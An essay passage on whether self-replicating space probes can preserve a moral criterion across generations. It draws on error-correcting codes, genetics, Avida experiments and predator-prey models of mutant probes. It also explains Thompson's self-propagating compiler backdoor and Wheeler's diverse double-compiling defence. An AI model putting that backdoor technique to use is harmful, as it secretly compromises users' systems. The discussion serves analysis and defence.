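The equipment that checks a probe is itself copied, so it can inherit faults. In *Re: Is this stuff for real?*, a post to a nanotechnology newsgroup, Phoenix (1991) proposed a nanomachine that can't switch itself on. A new copy sends the contents of its memory to its parent, which activates it only if every program is correct. Phoenix thought this would catch practically any error in memory.

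Phoenix worried more about hardware. A computer can read its own memory, but it needs sensors to detect anything else. Suppose a machine has to recognise dioxin, and the arm that builds its detector goes slightly wrong. The machine can check the new detector only with another detector, which the same arm may have built. Phoenix began the post hoping to show that engineers could prevent mutation, but by the end he had "managed to unconvince" himself. In a probe, the equivalent of the dioxin detector would be whatever recognises suffering.

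Software can have the same fault. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an example in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A compiler is a program that turns human-readable source code into a program a machine can run, and programmers usually compile a new version of a compiler with the old one. Thompson altered a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. He also made it recognise its own source code and insert both alterations into the new compiler. He could then delete both alterations from the source. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the altered compiler would still produce a corrupt one.

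In a probe, the criterion's text corresponds to the source, and the machinery that turns the text into a working judge corresponds to the compiler. Even a perfect check of the text would miss corruption in that machinery. Thompson's trick took careful design, and a cosmic ray is very unlikely to produce something similar. A probe that rewrites its own software could do so more easily, by mistake or otherwise. Phoenix's faulty arm needs no design, since it passes on its defect simply by building.

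David A. Wheeler answered Thompson in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). In his method, the tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second compiler of unrelated origin, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler contains no hidden code, the final program will match it bit for bit. If the two differ, the suspect may contain something its source does not. The second compiler can be slow or even faulty, as long as it doesn't contain the same hidden code.

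Builders could give a probe two sets of software tools, written by separate teams, and have every generation run Wheeler's test. That would make a hidden change like Thompson's much harder to pass on. The two sets would lose some of their independence after launch, though, because the same factory would print the chips that run both. The test compares programs, so it would also miss a worn sensor. A sealed reference computer from home would stay independent for longer, but any copy the lineage made would come from the same factory.

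### Instructions that turn to garbage

Another way to prevent evolution is to make every error fatal. In March 1991 a newsgroup reader credited Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer who later co-wrote *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, with suggesting that builders encrypt their replicators' genes. Schneider (1991), in *Re: Hardware Error Checking*, called this an elegant solution and preferred it to comparing copies. Schneider treated encryption and error-correcting codes as the same thing, but codes make errors rare, while encryption makes the remaining errors destructive.

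If a replicator's construction file is well encrypted, one wrong bit scrambles everything the machine decodes from it, whereas in an ordinary file it changes one detail of the machine. The Foresight Institute adopts this idea in its guidelines, recommending that replicators store their construction plans in a form where any copying error destroys the decoded information.

This would protect a moral-status criterion from the weakness in von Neumann's scheme, where a machine can still reproduce after a change to device D. If the probe encrypts the whole file as a unit, an error in the passage about suffering also ruins the welding instructions, and the child is never built. But many common ciphers work on blocks of 128 bits, and an error garbles only its own block and perhaps a little of the next. With such a cipher, a probe could end up with a scrambled criterion and a working factory, which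 is worse than no encryption. The builders would need a method that makes every decoded bit depend on the entire file.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* proposes a simpler, related safeguard, a checksum that works as an activation key and halts construction if the file has changed. A fault in the part that compares checksums could disable it. Encryption is harder to bypass, because the machine has nothing to build from until it decodes the file. But the probe must hold the decoded plans while it builds. If a fault led it to copy those plans instead of the encrypted file, and its children to read them directly, the protection would end and its descendants would save the effort of decoding.

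*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recommends a brittle design, in which small changes nearly always break the machine. It notes that von Neumann wanted machines that could evolve, so he preferred a recipe of building steps to a blueprint of the finished product. Small changes to a recipe can have effects ranging from slight to drastic, which gives evolution more variation to act on than a blueprint does. Ellery and Eiben go further and raise the possibility of replicators in which every mutation is fatal, citing experiments with digital organisms that copy themselves but can't evolve. Such brittleness protects whatever the machine needs to copy itself, but it protects a moral-status criterion only if the builders tie that criterion to the rest of the design, for example by encrypting the whole file.

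None of these measures protects against faults outside the file. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Yudkowsky describes prion-like defects that machines could pass on without any change to their instructions, so the encrypted plans would still decode perfectly in every generation. He also asks whether anyone has audited a design against all of its probable small mutations. For a probe, such an audit would have to cover mutations of the factory as well as the file, and the builders would have to do it before they knew what materials later factories would use.

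### Partial control

Ellery and Eiben don't claim to have stopped evolution. They expect copying errors eventually if the population outgrows any cap, so on one reading their codes only slow evolution. They end by asking whether builders might allow some learning and evolution and steer it, for example by building knowledge into a neural network before it starts to learn, or by choosing the measure of success that determines which designs survive. They are sceptical because, they argue, partial control is more dangerous than none, offering "an illusion of control where there is none".

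Ellery and Eiben's remark is about steered learning and evolution, but it also applies to a probe that protects the text of its moral-status criterion with excellent error-correcting codes and interprets that text using sensors and networks that each generation rebuilds and retunes.

Taken literally, the verdict is too strong. Every layer of Ellery and Eiben's design gives only partial control, and a probe with five copies of its plans is surely safer than the same probe with one. The verdict is more convincing when applied to the people who decide whether to launch. Builders who would never release an unguarded lineage might release one whose codes fail once in 100 trillion copyings, even though that figure does not account for the arm, the detector or the compiler.

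## Conserved genes and digital organisms

No lineage of probes exists to study, but living things have copied genes for more than three billion years, and some of those genes have hardly changed. In discussing error-correcting codes, Ellery and Eiben mention two famous examples: the genes for histones, proteins that package DNA, and the HOX genes, which lay out an animal's body from head to tail. They connect the stability of the HOX genes with the engineer Gérard Battail's theory that DNA contains nested error-correcting codes. If Battail is right, careful copying alone can keep a gene stable for half a billion years, and builders could preserve a moral-status criterion the same way. Biologists usually explain the stability by natural selection, since organisms with altered versions of these genes die or leave fewer offspring. Selection would protect a criterion much less, because a probe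 with an altered criterion might leave as many offspring as one with the original, or more.

### What has hardly changed

Histone H4 is one of the proteins that DNA winds around. *Nucleosome structure incorporated histone acetylation site prediction in arabidopsis thaliana* reports that the human version and the version in thale cress, a small weed, match at 98.0% of their positions and differ only at the 60th and 72nd. Plants and animals have evolved separately for over a billion years, according to *Histone H1 Variants in Arabidopsis Are Subject to Numerous Post-Translational Modifications*. The human and thale cress versions of H2B, another of the proteins that DNA winds around, match at only 80%.

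Human cells miscopy about one DNA base in 100 million. A stretch of DNA with no function changes at roughly that rate in each generation. At one generation a year, each base in the stretch would have changed about ten times in each lineage since plants and animals diverged. The plant and animal versions would now match at about one base in four, as expected by chance with four possible bases.

Ultraconserved elements are harder to explain. In 2004 geneticists reported 481 stretches of DNA, each at least 200 bases long, that are identical in humans, mice and rats. Gross (2007) notes in *Are "Ultraconserved" Genetic Elements Really Indispensable?* that rodents and primates separated about 80 million years ago. Even if both had bred only once every ten years, 200 functionless bases would have accumulated about 32 changes across the two lineages, and the chance of no change would be about one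 in 80 trillion. The human genome has only three billion bases, so luck can't account for even one such stretch.

In *The Evolution of Ultraconserved Elements in Vertebrates*, Cummins, Watson and colleagues (2024) used a looser definition and found 12,813 elements. On average, these match the human version at 98% of bases in other placental mammals, 89% in birds and reptiles, and 86% in the coelacanth, a fish whose ancestors split from ours more than 370 million years ago.

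HOX proteins have changed a great deal, except in the homeodomain, a section of 60 amino acids that binds DNA. *Diversification and Functional Evolution of HOX Proteins* (Singh and Krumlauf, 2022) reviews experiments in which vertebrate HOX genes, placed in fruit flies, still gave body regions their proper identity after 600 million years of separate evolution. Yet small differences can matter a great deal. The homeodomains of two fly proteins, Antennapedia and Sex combs reduced, differ at only five positions, and Gehring (1993) reported that four amino acids determine what is specific to Antennapedia's function. Other changes matter little. *A class act* (Manak and Scott, 1994) reports that homeodomains keep the same folded shape even when only 15 of their 60 amino acids match. The percentage of matching symbols is therefore a poor guide to whether a text still does the same thing. Replacing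 "suffer" with "reason" in the sentence "A being counts if it can suffer" would leave most of the letters intact but change the criterion for which beings count.

The genetic code is the set of rules cells use to read DNA, translating three-letter words called codons into amino acids. *What Froze the Genetic Code?* (Ribas de Pouplana, Torres and Rafels-Ybern, 2017) describes it as mostly stable for over three billion years. *Frozen Accident Pushing 50* counts 23 variants in one survey, and the deviations occur mainly in organelles and in parasitic or symbiotic bacteria with very small genomes.

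### Why these texts lasted

Purifying selection is the process that removes harmful variants. Mutations occur in vital genes as in any others, but carriers of most altered versions leave few or no descendants, so nearly all survivors have the old version. The paper *Arabidopsis thaliana* attributes the constancy of H4 to strong purifying selection. This selection acts on what the gene does. Because 64 codons encode only 20 amino acids, the DNA sequence for H4 can change while the protein stays the same.

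Battail's alternative, better protection against error, resembles one side of the debate over ultraconserved elements. *Deletion of Ultraconserved Elements Yields Viable Mice* considers whether cells repair these stretches of DNA unusually well or selection removes the variants. Data on human genetic variation favour selection, and according to *Non-Random Association of Ultraconserved Genomic Elements (UCE) with Human Genes* the elements mutate as often as the rest of the genome. But mice survived after researchers deleted some of the elements, and nearly all the known mutations in the elements have no obvious effect. In November 2026, Fedorova, Lebedev and colleagues still called the biological basis unresolved in *Ultraconserved Elements Mark Genes Involved in Multilayered Regulation and Human Development*.

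One possible answer is that the harm is real but too small to notice in a laboratory. Mice with a variant that leaves them 0.1% fewer offspring per generation look healthy, yet after 10,000 generations the variant is 22,000 times rarer relative to its rivals. Small disadvantages would work against a criterion in the same way. In the running example, a ten-year survey before mining slows a probe by 1%, so where probes that survey compete for the same sites with probes that don't, a similar decline would take only about 1,000 generations.

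A criterion could stand in any of three relations to a probe's success at copying itself:

- If it makes no difference, it is neutral, and it drifts at the rate of copying errors.
- If it slows the probe down or denies it resources, it is costly, and selection favours variants without it.
- If the probe can't reproduce without it, purifying selection protects it, as it protects H4.

Neutral drift is a minor danger over these distances. If each probe copied its criterion only as accurately as a human cell copies DNA, with no error-correcting code, the 250-bit sentence would have about a 5% chance of changing over the 20,000 copyings of a line across the galaxy. H4 needed selection to conserve it because it has been through hundreds of millions of generations.

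A criterion that makes probes leave inhabited moons alone reduces how much they can build, perhaps mostly because they have to survey for life. If one system in 10,000 contains life, and a probe that spares it loses everything it would have built there, the average loss is 0.01% per generation, a hundred times less than the loss from surveying. Selection would then act mainly against checking for life.

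*Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators* (LaBar, Hintze and Adami, 2015) describes an experiment by Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman on the virus Qβ. In a test tube that supplied the copying enzyme, the virus's genome shrank to a minimum, losing genes that it needed inside a bacterium but that were only a burden in the tube. A criterion that helped probes in one kind of system could likewise become a burden in the next.

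### Tying the criterion to something vital

The genetic code suggests how builders might move a criterion from the burdensome group to the protected one. Changing the meaning of one codon alters every protein that uses it at once. *Genetic Code Evolution Reveals the Neutral Emergence of Mutational Robustness* compares this to mutating every occurrence of the codon in the genome, and reports that such changes are routinely lethal in a range of organisms. The protection is not absolute, because engineers have made organisms with altered codes, though *The genetic code at the balance point of error and demand* notes that these grow or reproduce less well. Natural exceptions also cluster in very small genomes, where fewer proteins depend on any one codon.

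Encrypting the whole construction file, as Merkle suggested for replicators in general, would tie the text of the criterion to the welding instructions in this way. Tying the interpretation of that text to copying is harder. The builders could make the network that recognises suffering also do a job that copying requires, such as detecting faults in the factory's robots. Selection would then protect whatever serves that second job. But the judgement of suffering could still change while the fault detector kept working, because a few changes to a mostly intact structure can switch its function, as the two fly proteins show.

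Gene duplication shows another way the tie can fail. Singh and Krumlauf explain that when a genome acquires a spare copy of a vital gene, one copy must keep the old function, while the other can accumulate mutations and is often lost. Genes have no majority vote like the one that guards a probe's file, so the spare is unprotected. If a later probe built a separate fault detector, its suffering detector would be in the same position as the spare gene, and dropping it would save effort.

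None of these ties reaches conduct, because a probe could still ignore its own correct verdict.

### Eigen's error threshold

The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in 1971 how long a text selection can maintain. Let μ be the chance of miscopying one symbol, L the number of symbols, and σ the advantage of the correct version, meaning how many times more offspring it leaves than the average of its competitors. A copy is perfect with probability (1 − μ)ᴸ. The correct version holds its place only if its advantage outweighs its losses to miscopying, so σ(1 − μ)ᴸ must exceed 1. Taking logarithms gives, for small μ,

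L < ln σ / μ

If a molecule copies itself with one error per 1,000 symbols and leaves ten times as many offspring as its rivals, selection can maintain about 2,300 symbols, which is the natural logarithm of 10 (about 2.3) divided by the error rate. In a longer message, errors accumulate faster than selection removes them, and the original is lost among its variants. *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) gives limits of roughly 100 to 1,000 symbols for copying without proofreading. Unlike the runaway wear in Kowald's model, this loss can happen while the copying machinery stays just as accurate.

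The same formula applies to a probe, assuming that a correct probe leaves twice as many offspring as the average faulty one and that copying errors affect one bit in a billion.

| Text | Advantage σ | Errors per symbol | Longest text selection can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple self-copying molecule | 10 | 10⁻³ | 2,300 symbols |
| Probe's plans, one copy | 2 | 10⁻⁹ | 690 million bits |
| Probe's plans, five copies with voting | 2 | 10⁻²⁶ | 7 × 10²⁵ bits |
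| A rule that makes no difference to copying | 1 | any | 0 |

With a single copy, plans of a trillion bits would be more than a thousand times longer than the limit, and the design would be lost. With five copies, the plans are far below the limit. In the bottom row, σ is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so selection can't maintain even one symbol of the rule, which lasts only as long as accurate copying preserves it.

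Life could not have started with that kind of accuracy, because an accurate copying machine needs a long genome to describe it, and a long genome needs an accurate copying machine. *Hypercycle* calls this problem Eigen's paradox and adds that genomes tend to be about as long as the inverse of their error rate. *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (2025) reports that RNA viruses fit this rule. Engineers can avoid the problem by writing the code before launch, which is probably the largest advantage a probe has over a gene.

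Eigen's formula assumes that a single error removes the advantage. If some errors are harmless, the limit rises, though *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* finds the increase modest for plausible proportions of harmless errors. *Stochastic Multistability of Clonallike States in the Eigen Model* (2025) adds random fluctuations to the model and finds a further threshold that also falls in proportion to length.

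### Slower copiers that won

Avida is software in which short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for memory and processor time. Generations pass quickly, so researchers can watch evolution happen and repeat it.

Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, describe an experiment that they and colleagues published in 2001. They let each of 40 strains evolve for 1,000 generations in two settings that differed only in mutation rate, which was four times as high in one as in the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the strain from the low-mutation setting copied itself at least 50% faster than its counterpart, and in two of those pairs more than ten times faster. The researchers then had the two strains in each of the 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster strain won every time at low rates, but the slower one drove it to extinction every time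 at high rates.

The slow strains won because they tolerated mutations better. A strain's growth depends on its copying speed multiplied by the share of its offspring that remain viable. In Wilke and Adami's example, strain A copies itself 10% faster than strain B, but mutations cut its viable offspring twice as steeply, so strain B wins once there are more than about 0.48 mutations per copying. This effect is called "survival of the flattest" because the winners occupy a low, broad hill in the fitness landscape, where a mutation does little harm, while the losers occupy a high, narrow peak. Wilke and Adami acknowledged that nobody had yet shown it clearly in viruses, though researchers later ran laboratory experiments with viruses that infect bacteria. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* describes a digital experiment in which the share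 of lethal mutations fell as populations of self-copying neural networks evolved, which also suggests that evolution can favor tolerance of mutations.

Robustness to mutation would barely help careful probes compete with faster ones, because probes would mutate so rarely. Suppose a lineage that surveys moons is 1% slower than one that doesn't, but more robust by the margin in Wilke and Adami's example. It would win only if there were more than about one mutation in every 20 copyings. A probe with five copies of its plans suffers a wrong bit once in 100 trillion copyings, so the faster lineage would win. Error-correcting codes therefore make a careless variant rare, but also make it likely to win if it does appear.

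Avida cannot show how such a variant might appear through hardware. Its mutations alter only the program, and the virtual processor that runs the program never wears out, so Avida has no equivalent of Kowald's worn factories or Phoenix's faulty detector arm.

### Copiers that barely evolve

Ellery and Eiben's suggestion of replicators in which every mutation is fatal draws on another Avida study. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) generated a billion random programs at each of three lengths and found 170 in total that could copy themselves. They evolved each of these ten times, for 1,000 generations in a population of 3,600. All but about 3% more than doubled their fitness, and LaBar and colleagues called the exceptions evolutionarily sterile.

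The label "sterile" overstates the result, since it would include a strain that improved by 90%. When the researchers rewarded programs for performing logical operations, all 58 of the 15-instruction copiers evolved at least one new ability in at least one of ten runs. The researchers describe a replicator whose every mutation is lethal as a theoretical possibility, but they found none among those 58.

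Avida's standard ancestor, the only program written by a person, was the least able to evolve new abilities, acquiring any in just one run out of ten. A single program is weak evidence, but it suggests that a designed machine may start out more brittle than a random one, even when nobody intends it.

In a follow-up that resembles the Qβ experiment, the same team fixed program length at 15 instructions and sorted 75 new copiers by how they copied themselves. In the larger class, 26 of the 62 copiers evolved new abilities. When the team repeated the test on descendants that had first evolved for speed alone for 1,000 generations, only seven did. The mutations that made them faster had taken up the places where new abilities could arise. By analogy, a probe lineage that dropped its criterion to save time would be unlikely to evolve it back, particularly because nothing in a star system would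 reward a probe for recognising suffering the way Avida rewards programs for performing logic.

LaBar and colleagues also warn that replicators able to benefit from mutation may outcompete brittle ones. A brittle lineage with good error-correcting codes would produce almost no such rivals through errors in its own file, but it could still meet one that arose from a fault outside the file or came from another builder.

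## Models in which mutant probes prey on the others

A rival lineage could destroy careful probes as well as outpace them. A finished probe contains refined metal and working electronics, so a mutant that no longer recognised its relatives might take them apart for material. Astronomers and physicists have modelled this to find out whether it explains the absence of probes here. Their models weren't designed to study moral rules, but they track an original design alongside an altered one, and the builders of a moral-status criterion would need to know about both.

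### The quarrel over prudence

According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the computer scientist Michael Arbib was the first to suggest self-replicating probes in the scientific literature, in 1974, and in the same passage he asked, "What if they start to mutate?" Tipler made the probes famous a few years later. *Physics Today* printed letters replying to him in 1982, and some correspondents warned that radiation might alter the machines' programs and so change their objectives, according to a summary in the newsletter *Science Frontiers*.

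In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman turned this worry into an argument against Tipler, whose case rested partly on cost. According to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), Tipler thought a civilisation need build only a few probes, whose descendants would fill the galaxy within 300 million years at no further cost to the senders. Sagan and Newman replied that such machines are too much like viruses. As Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) summarises their view, the probes would spread unchecked and endanger their makers and every species they met, so any civilisation able to build them would see the danger and refuse. The absence of probes would then be evidence that such civilisations are prudent. Sagan and Newman also assumed a much higher replication rate than Tipler had, at which the probes would have used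 up a huge share of the galaxy's raw materials.

The argument that civilisations would refrain from building self-replicating probes needs everyone in every civilisation to be prudent. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, doubts that a ban could hold, because past a certain level of technology a few people could launch a fleet illegally.

Tipler had already conceded that mutation was dangerous, but he thought engineers could build in restrictions that would make any mutant fail from the start. *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI* (2024) likewise holds that builders can prevent mutation to any degree they choose. The earlier calculation with five copies showed that this is nearly true of the stored file, but it is much less true of the arms and sensors.

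In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Wiley argues that if we can't imagine a group of brilliant and wise humans turning into a cancer that consumes the galaxy, we shouldn't expect it of equally intelligent probes, which would notice when one of their offspring was badly abnormal. That seems fair for runaway replication, but the same comparison suggests that the probes' moral-status criteria would change. Wise humans who explored for 20 million years would almost certainly change their minds about which beings count, as people have done repeatedly in the past few centuries, and they wouldn't think their children abnormal for doing so.

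### Predators behind the front

In 2005 the astrobiologists Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand complained that writers on galactic colonisation assumed exponential growth and ignored ecology. They argued that evolving machines might come to prey on one another, and that a food chain of probes would spread more slowly than a population without predators. They did not build a model, and doubted that anyone could choose its parameters with confidence. Forgan suggests that mutants might prey on other probes because cannibalising one is probably the most energy-efficient way to make a copy.

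Wiley objects that predators can't easily catch their prey between the stars, because probes leave home in all directions at top speed. A predator can strike only while its victim is in a star system building copies, and the predator has to stop and build copies too. The predators therefore spread at about the same speed as the originals, but they start later and from a different place. Wiley compares the result to bacteria in a petri dish, with a second disk growing inside the first.

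Suppose a mutant arises at a star M. Originals reach any other star by the shortest route from home, while mutants have to come by way of M. By the triangle inequality, the route through M is never shorter, so at equal speeds the mutants can't arrive first anywhere. They arrive alone only where the shortest route from home runs through M, a region that Wiley calls the predator's shadow. If mutants arose at enough places around home, their shadows could join up and surround the originals.

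In the running example, probes advance 5 light years every 1,000 years. Suppose a predatory mutant arises 100 light years east of home in year 20,000. The originals reach a star 100 light years west of home in the same year, and the mutants reach it in year 60,000. The gap is also 40,000 years at stars 1,000 or 50,000 light years to the west. The originals therefore carry their criterion to every western star first, but hold each star for only 40,000 years if the predators are perfectly lethal. Wiley concedes that in a finite galaxy such predators would eventually wipe out defenceless prey.

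If the builders want the galaxy explored, this is almost as good as having no predators. But the inhabitants of a western moon would get 40,000 years of probes with the builders' criterion, then probes that might not have it for an indefinite period.

### Forgan's 500 stars

Forgan put Chyba and Hand's idea into the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to describe predators and prey. For R original probes and P mutants at a single star, leaving out traffic with other stars, the equations are

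dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − cRP

dP/dt = fRP − mP

The originals multiply at rate b until they approach K, the number the star's resources can support, and mutants eat them at a rate set by c. The mutants multiply only by eating originals, at a rate set by f, and otherwise die off at rate m. Forgan counted probes in thousands and time in millions of years, with b = 0.6, c = 1.333, f = 1, m = 1 and K = 20.

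Forgan scattered 500 stars through a ring between about 23,000 and 33,000 light years from the centre of the galaxy, connected them all with the shortest possible set of links, and let both kinds of probe move along the links. At a single star with unlimited resources, the two populations rise and fall in cycles of 8.6 million years. With limited resources, these oscillations die down. In the full network, the populations at individual stars went through damped oscillations with a period of 9.17 million years. When Forgan varied the originals' growth rate from star to star, the oscillations persisted, with a main period of 8.77 million years. When he varied the resources, the total population had no clear period.

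Large numbers of originals survived in every case. Without traffic between stars, the populations settle at 1,000 originals and about 430 mutants per star, although each star could support 20,000 originals. Forgan concluded that predation reduces the number of probes but leaves far too many to explain why nobody has seen one.

The nine-million-year cycle comes from the model's rates, under which the originals need more than a million years to double. If they doubled every 1,000 years, and the other rates rose to match, a cycle would take about 7,400 years. The originals survive on either timescale because the mutants eat only probes and starve when probes become scarce. That diet would also make the mutants fairly harmless to everyone else, since a probe that never mines has no reason to mine an inhabited moon, whatever it believes about the creatures living there.

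### Mutants that can also mine

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, think this diet is unrealistic. Foxes starve without rabbits, but a probe carries mining equipment, and a mutation that spoils its ability to recognise relatives is unlikely to make it feed on nothing else. They add a term for ordinary resources. With x originals and y mutants, their equations are

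dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| α | Growth of the originals | 1 |
| β | Originals lost to mutants | 0.5 |
| δ | Mutants gained by eating originals | 0.1 |
| γ | Death rate of the mutants | 0.2 |
| A | Growth of the mutants from ordinary resources | 0.95 |
| B | Rate at which originals turn into mutants | 0.01 |

The units of time are arbitrary, since nobody knows the real coefficients, and Chen and colleagues care only about the general behaviour.

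Without A and B, these are the textbook equations, and both populations cycle indefinitely around a balance of two originals and two mutants. Adding A removes this balance. The equations still have a second balance point, but it lies at about minus seven originals, which is physically meaningless. The mutants now grow at 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75 even with nothing to hunt, so their numbers never stop rising. The originals grow at 1 − 0.01 − 0.5y, which is negative once y exceeds 1.98, so they head for extinction whatever the starting numbers.

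Chen and colleagues start one run with 300 original probes and 300 mutants. By their figures, the originals fall to one in about 0.03 units of time, roughly a twentieth of the time they would need to double if left alone. The mutants then keep multiplying, and the total probe population thrives. Chen and colleagues conclude that predation is an even weaker explanation for the absence of probes than Forgan had thought. They expect new predators to replace the old ones repeatedly.

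The mutants win by preying on the originals, even though they breed more slowly. Left alone, the originals would grow at 0.99 and the mutants at 0.75. The originals disappear even with B at zero and a single mutation at the start, so the result doesn't need a steady supply of mutants. To prevent this, the builders have to prevent the mutation in every copying, of which there are 100 billion in the running example.

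Chen and colleagues' model includes mining mutants but no distances, so every mutant can meet every original and the speed of the collapse means little at galactic scale. Wiley's geometry would still hold, and the takeover would pass through one star system after another behind the expanding front. Forgan's model includes distances but no mining mutants.

### A mutant that has only lost the criterion

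Chen and colleagues do not discuss moral rules, so applying their model to a moral-status criterion is an inference. The predator in their model is a probe whose self-recognition has failed. The criterion is a separate rule, so a probe could lose either one and keep the other.

A mutant that has lost only the moral-status criterion still recognises its relatives and leaves them alone, so β and δ are zero and nothing drives the originals to extinction. With the other published values, the originals outgrow the mutants, which stay at about 4% of the population only because new mutations keep adding to them. That figure is too reassuring, because it assumes that the mutants grow more slowly, and there is no reason why losing a moral rule should make a probe worse at mining.

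If the mutant grows as fast as the originals, only mutation reduces the originals' share, by 1% per unit of time at the published value of B. The kind of error-correcting codes that Ellery and Eiben recommend would make B negligible for the criterion's text. If the mutant grows faster, it takes over by competing on speed and resources, without preying on the originals.

A mutant probe could instead prey on its relatives but still apply the moral-status criterion correctly. It would drive out the original probes and carry the criterion across the galaxy. The builders' design would go extinct, but any creature that could suffer would be as safe as before.

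The takeover still puts the criterion at risk, because every later probe would descend from one mutant and inherit any other faults it had. Biologists call it hitchhiking when a useless or even harmful mutation spreads because it shares a genome with a successful one. Suppose one probe in 1,000 misreads the criterion when a predator arises. The misreading then has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming universal, however little it helps its carriers. Over 1,000 takeovers under the same conditions, there would be a 63% chance that at least one spread a misreading.

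All this assumes that probes can't suffer. If they can, the criterion protects them too, and a mutant that still followed it would not prey on other probes. Every predator would therefore have a corrupted copy of the criterion, misread it or fail to act on it, and a predator takeover would leave a galaxy of probes that don't follow it.

### Should mutants destroy themselves?

Chen and colleagues advise against using a self-destruct code to stop all this. Builders could define "self" as a range of acceptable designs, and any new probe outside that range would shut down or lose the ability to gather material. Cells do something similar when they can't repair their DNA.

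Chen and colleagues argue that such a code ties gathering resources to self-recognition, so a single mutation is more likely to upset both. The mutant might then treat the originals as food and be unable to use anything else, which sets A to zero. Mutants of this kind would depend on the originals, and the total population would cycle or level off instead of growing exponentially. Chen and colleagues think it better to program nothing. Any predators that still arise will probably be able to mine, so they will replace the originals and keep growing, which is "the wanted behavior".

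It isn't what a builder who values the criterion wants. The equilibria of the same equations, with the other values as published, show that the two aims rank the outcomes differently. The third row uses a death rate chosen here for illustration, and the fourth is a case that Chen and colleagues worked out.

| Self-destruct code | A | γ | Originals | Mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.2 | Extinct | Grow without limit |
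| Backfires, so mutants can only hunt | 0 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Kills mutants slowly | 0.95 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Kills mutants fast, and they can only hunt | 0 | 5,000 | 47,600 | 2.0 |

The original probes survive in every row except the first, which Chen and colleagues prefer. The original design survives even the accident they fear, a code that produces pure hunters. A code that kills mutants slowly also works if they die faster than they can multiply by mining.

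The second row is less stable than it looks. The populations rise and fall, and probes come in whole numbers, so the mutants may eat the last original when few are left. The mutants would then starve, since they can't mine, and the lineage would end. (Ecologists use the term "attofox problem" for equations that let a population recover from a tiny fraction of an animal.) For builders who want the galaxy explored, extinction is the worst result in the table. Builders who would rather have no probes near an inhabited moon than probes that ignore its inhabitants should prefer extinction to the first row, unless they were sure that the winning mutants would keep the criterion.

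The claim that a code would create pure hunters is also weak. Chen and colleagues don't estimate how often this would happen. They offer only an analogy with viruses, in which a mutation that helps a variant spread may also change how sick it makes people. Builders could avoid any link between recognising relatives and mining in the child by putting the test in the parent, as Phoenix did with a parent that switches on only a correct copy. However, a parent can't catch changes that happen after launch, and Chen and colleagues point out that mutation need not happen during copying, so a 500-year journey leaves plenty of time for it.

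A strict test would add little to a lineage's risk of dying out. Suppose each probe builds two children, and the test wrongly destroys a healthy child with probability w. While there are still empty systems to move into, the chance that the lineage dies out is (w / (1 − w))². That is about one in 10,000 if the test destroys 1% of healthy children, and about 1.2% if it destroys 10%. Builders could therefore set the test to reject anything doubtful and still expect the probes to spread.

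Like any checker the lineage builds for itself, the test could confirm that the criterion's text was unchanged, but not that a probe interpreted it correctly. If it rejected every change in interpretation, it would also destroy a probe that had correctly worked out that some unfamiliar creature suffers.

Selection would also work against the test, because a probe whose test has stopped working loses no healthy children to false alarms. If a working test destroys 1% of healthy children, a probe with a broken test has about 1% more healthy children per generation.

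## Hanson's frontier, Shulman's reply and the cost of moral restraint

Careless probes can replace careful ones without attacking them, by reaching the same stars first. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled a race of this kind among interstellar colonists and concluded that those who put everything into expansion would come to make up the frontier. He did not discuss moral status, so applying his model to the criterion is an inference. But a probe that must look for living things before it mines would expand more slowly, and in Hanson's model slower colonists fall behind the frontier.

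### A frontier with nothing to spare

Hanson's colonists send out "seeds", which could be probes. A seed lands at an oasis, such as a star with useful material around it, builds a colony and launches more seeds. The colonists choose how long to stay, how many seeds to launch, how fast and how far the seeds fly, and how well to shield them. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever lands first.

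On average, the number of a colony's seeds that survive the flight to the next oasis is

G = R(s) / (C × A)

Here R(s) is the amount of resources the colony can devote to seeds after growing for s years, C is the amount needed to build one seed, and A is the number of seeds that must be launched for one to arrive. Growing for longer raises R, better shielding raises C, and a longer flight raises A. If a generation lasts T years from landing to landing and each seed travels a distance x, the lineage advances at speed x/T.

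Hanson proves that the colonies at the frontier have G equal to 1, even though colonies with a larger G multiply faster. Suppose that one seed in 20 arrives. A colony that stays 500 years and launches 100 seeds then has five offspring. A rival that leaves after 300 years with 20 seeds has only one, but it gains 200 years on the first colony in every generation. Faster rivals will overtake any frontier colony that averages more than one surviving seed, until the average falls to one.

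The seeds face the same pressure. If the risk per light year is constant, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth no more than a million seeds that are twice as hard to destroy. Colonists who fall behind try to catch up, so few stay to build anything lasting. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks standing.

A lineage that pauses to look for living things could not stay at the edge of such a wave. Some inhabited worlds might still survive, because colonists in a hurry take only the resources that allow the fastest growth, and a large planet with strong gravity may be too slow to mine. These worlds would survive by luck rather than out of respect, and their survival might not last. Hanson notes that slower waves, perhaps of colonists with different preferences, could follow and use what the first wave left.
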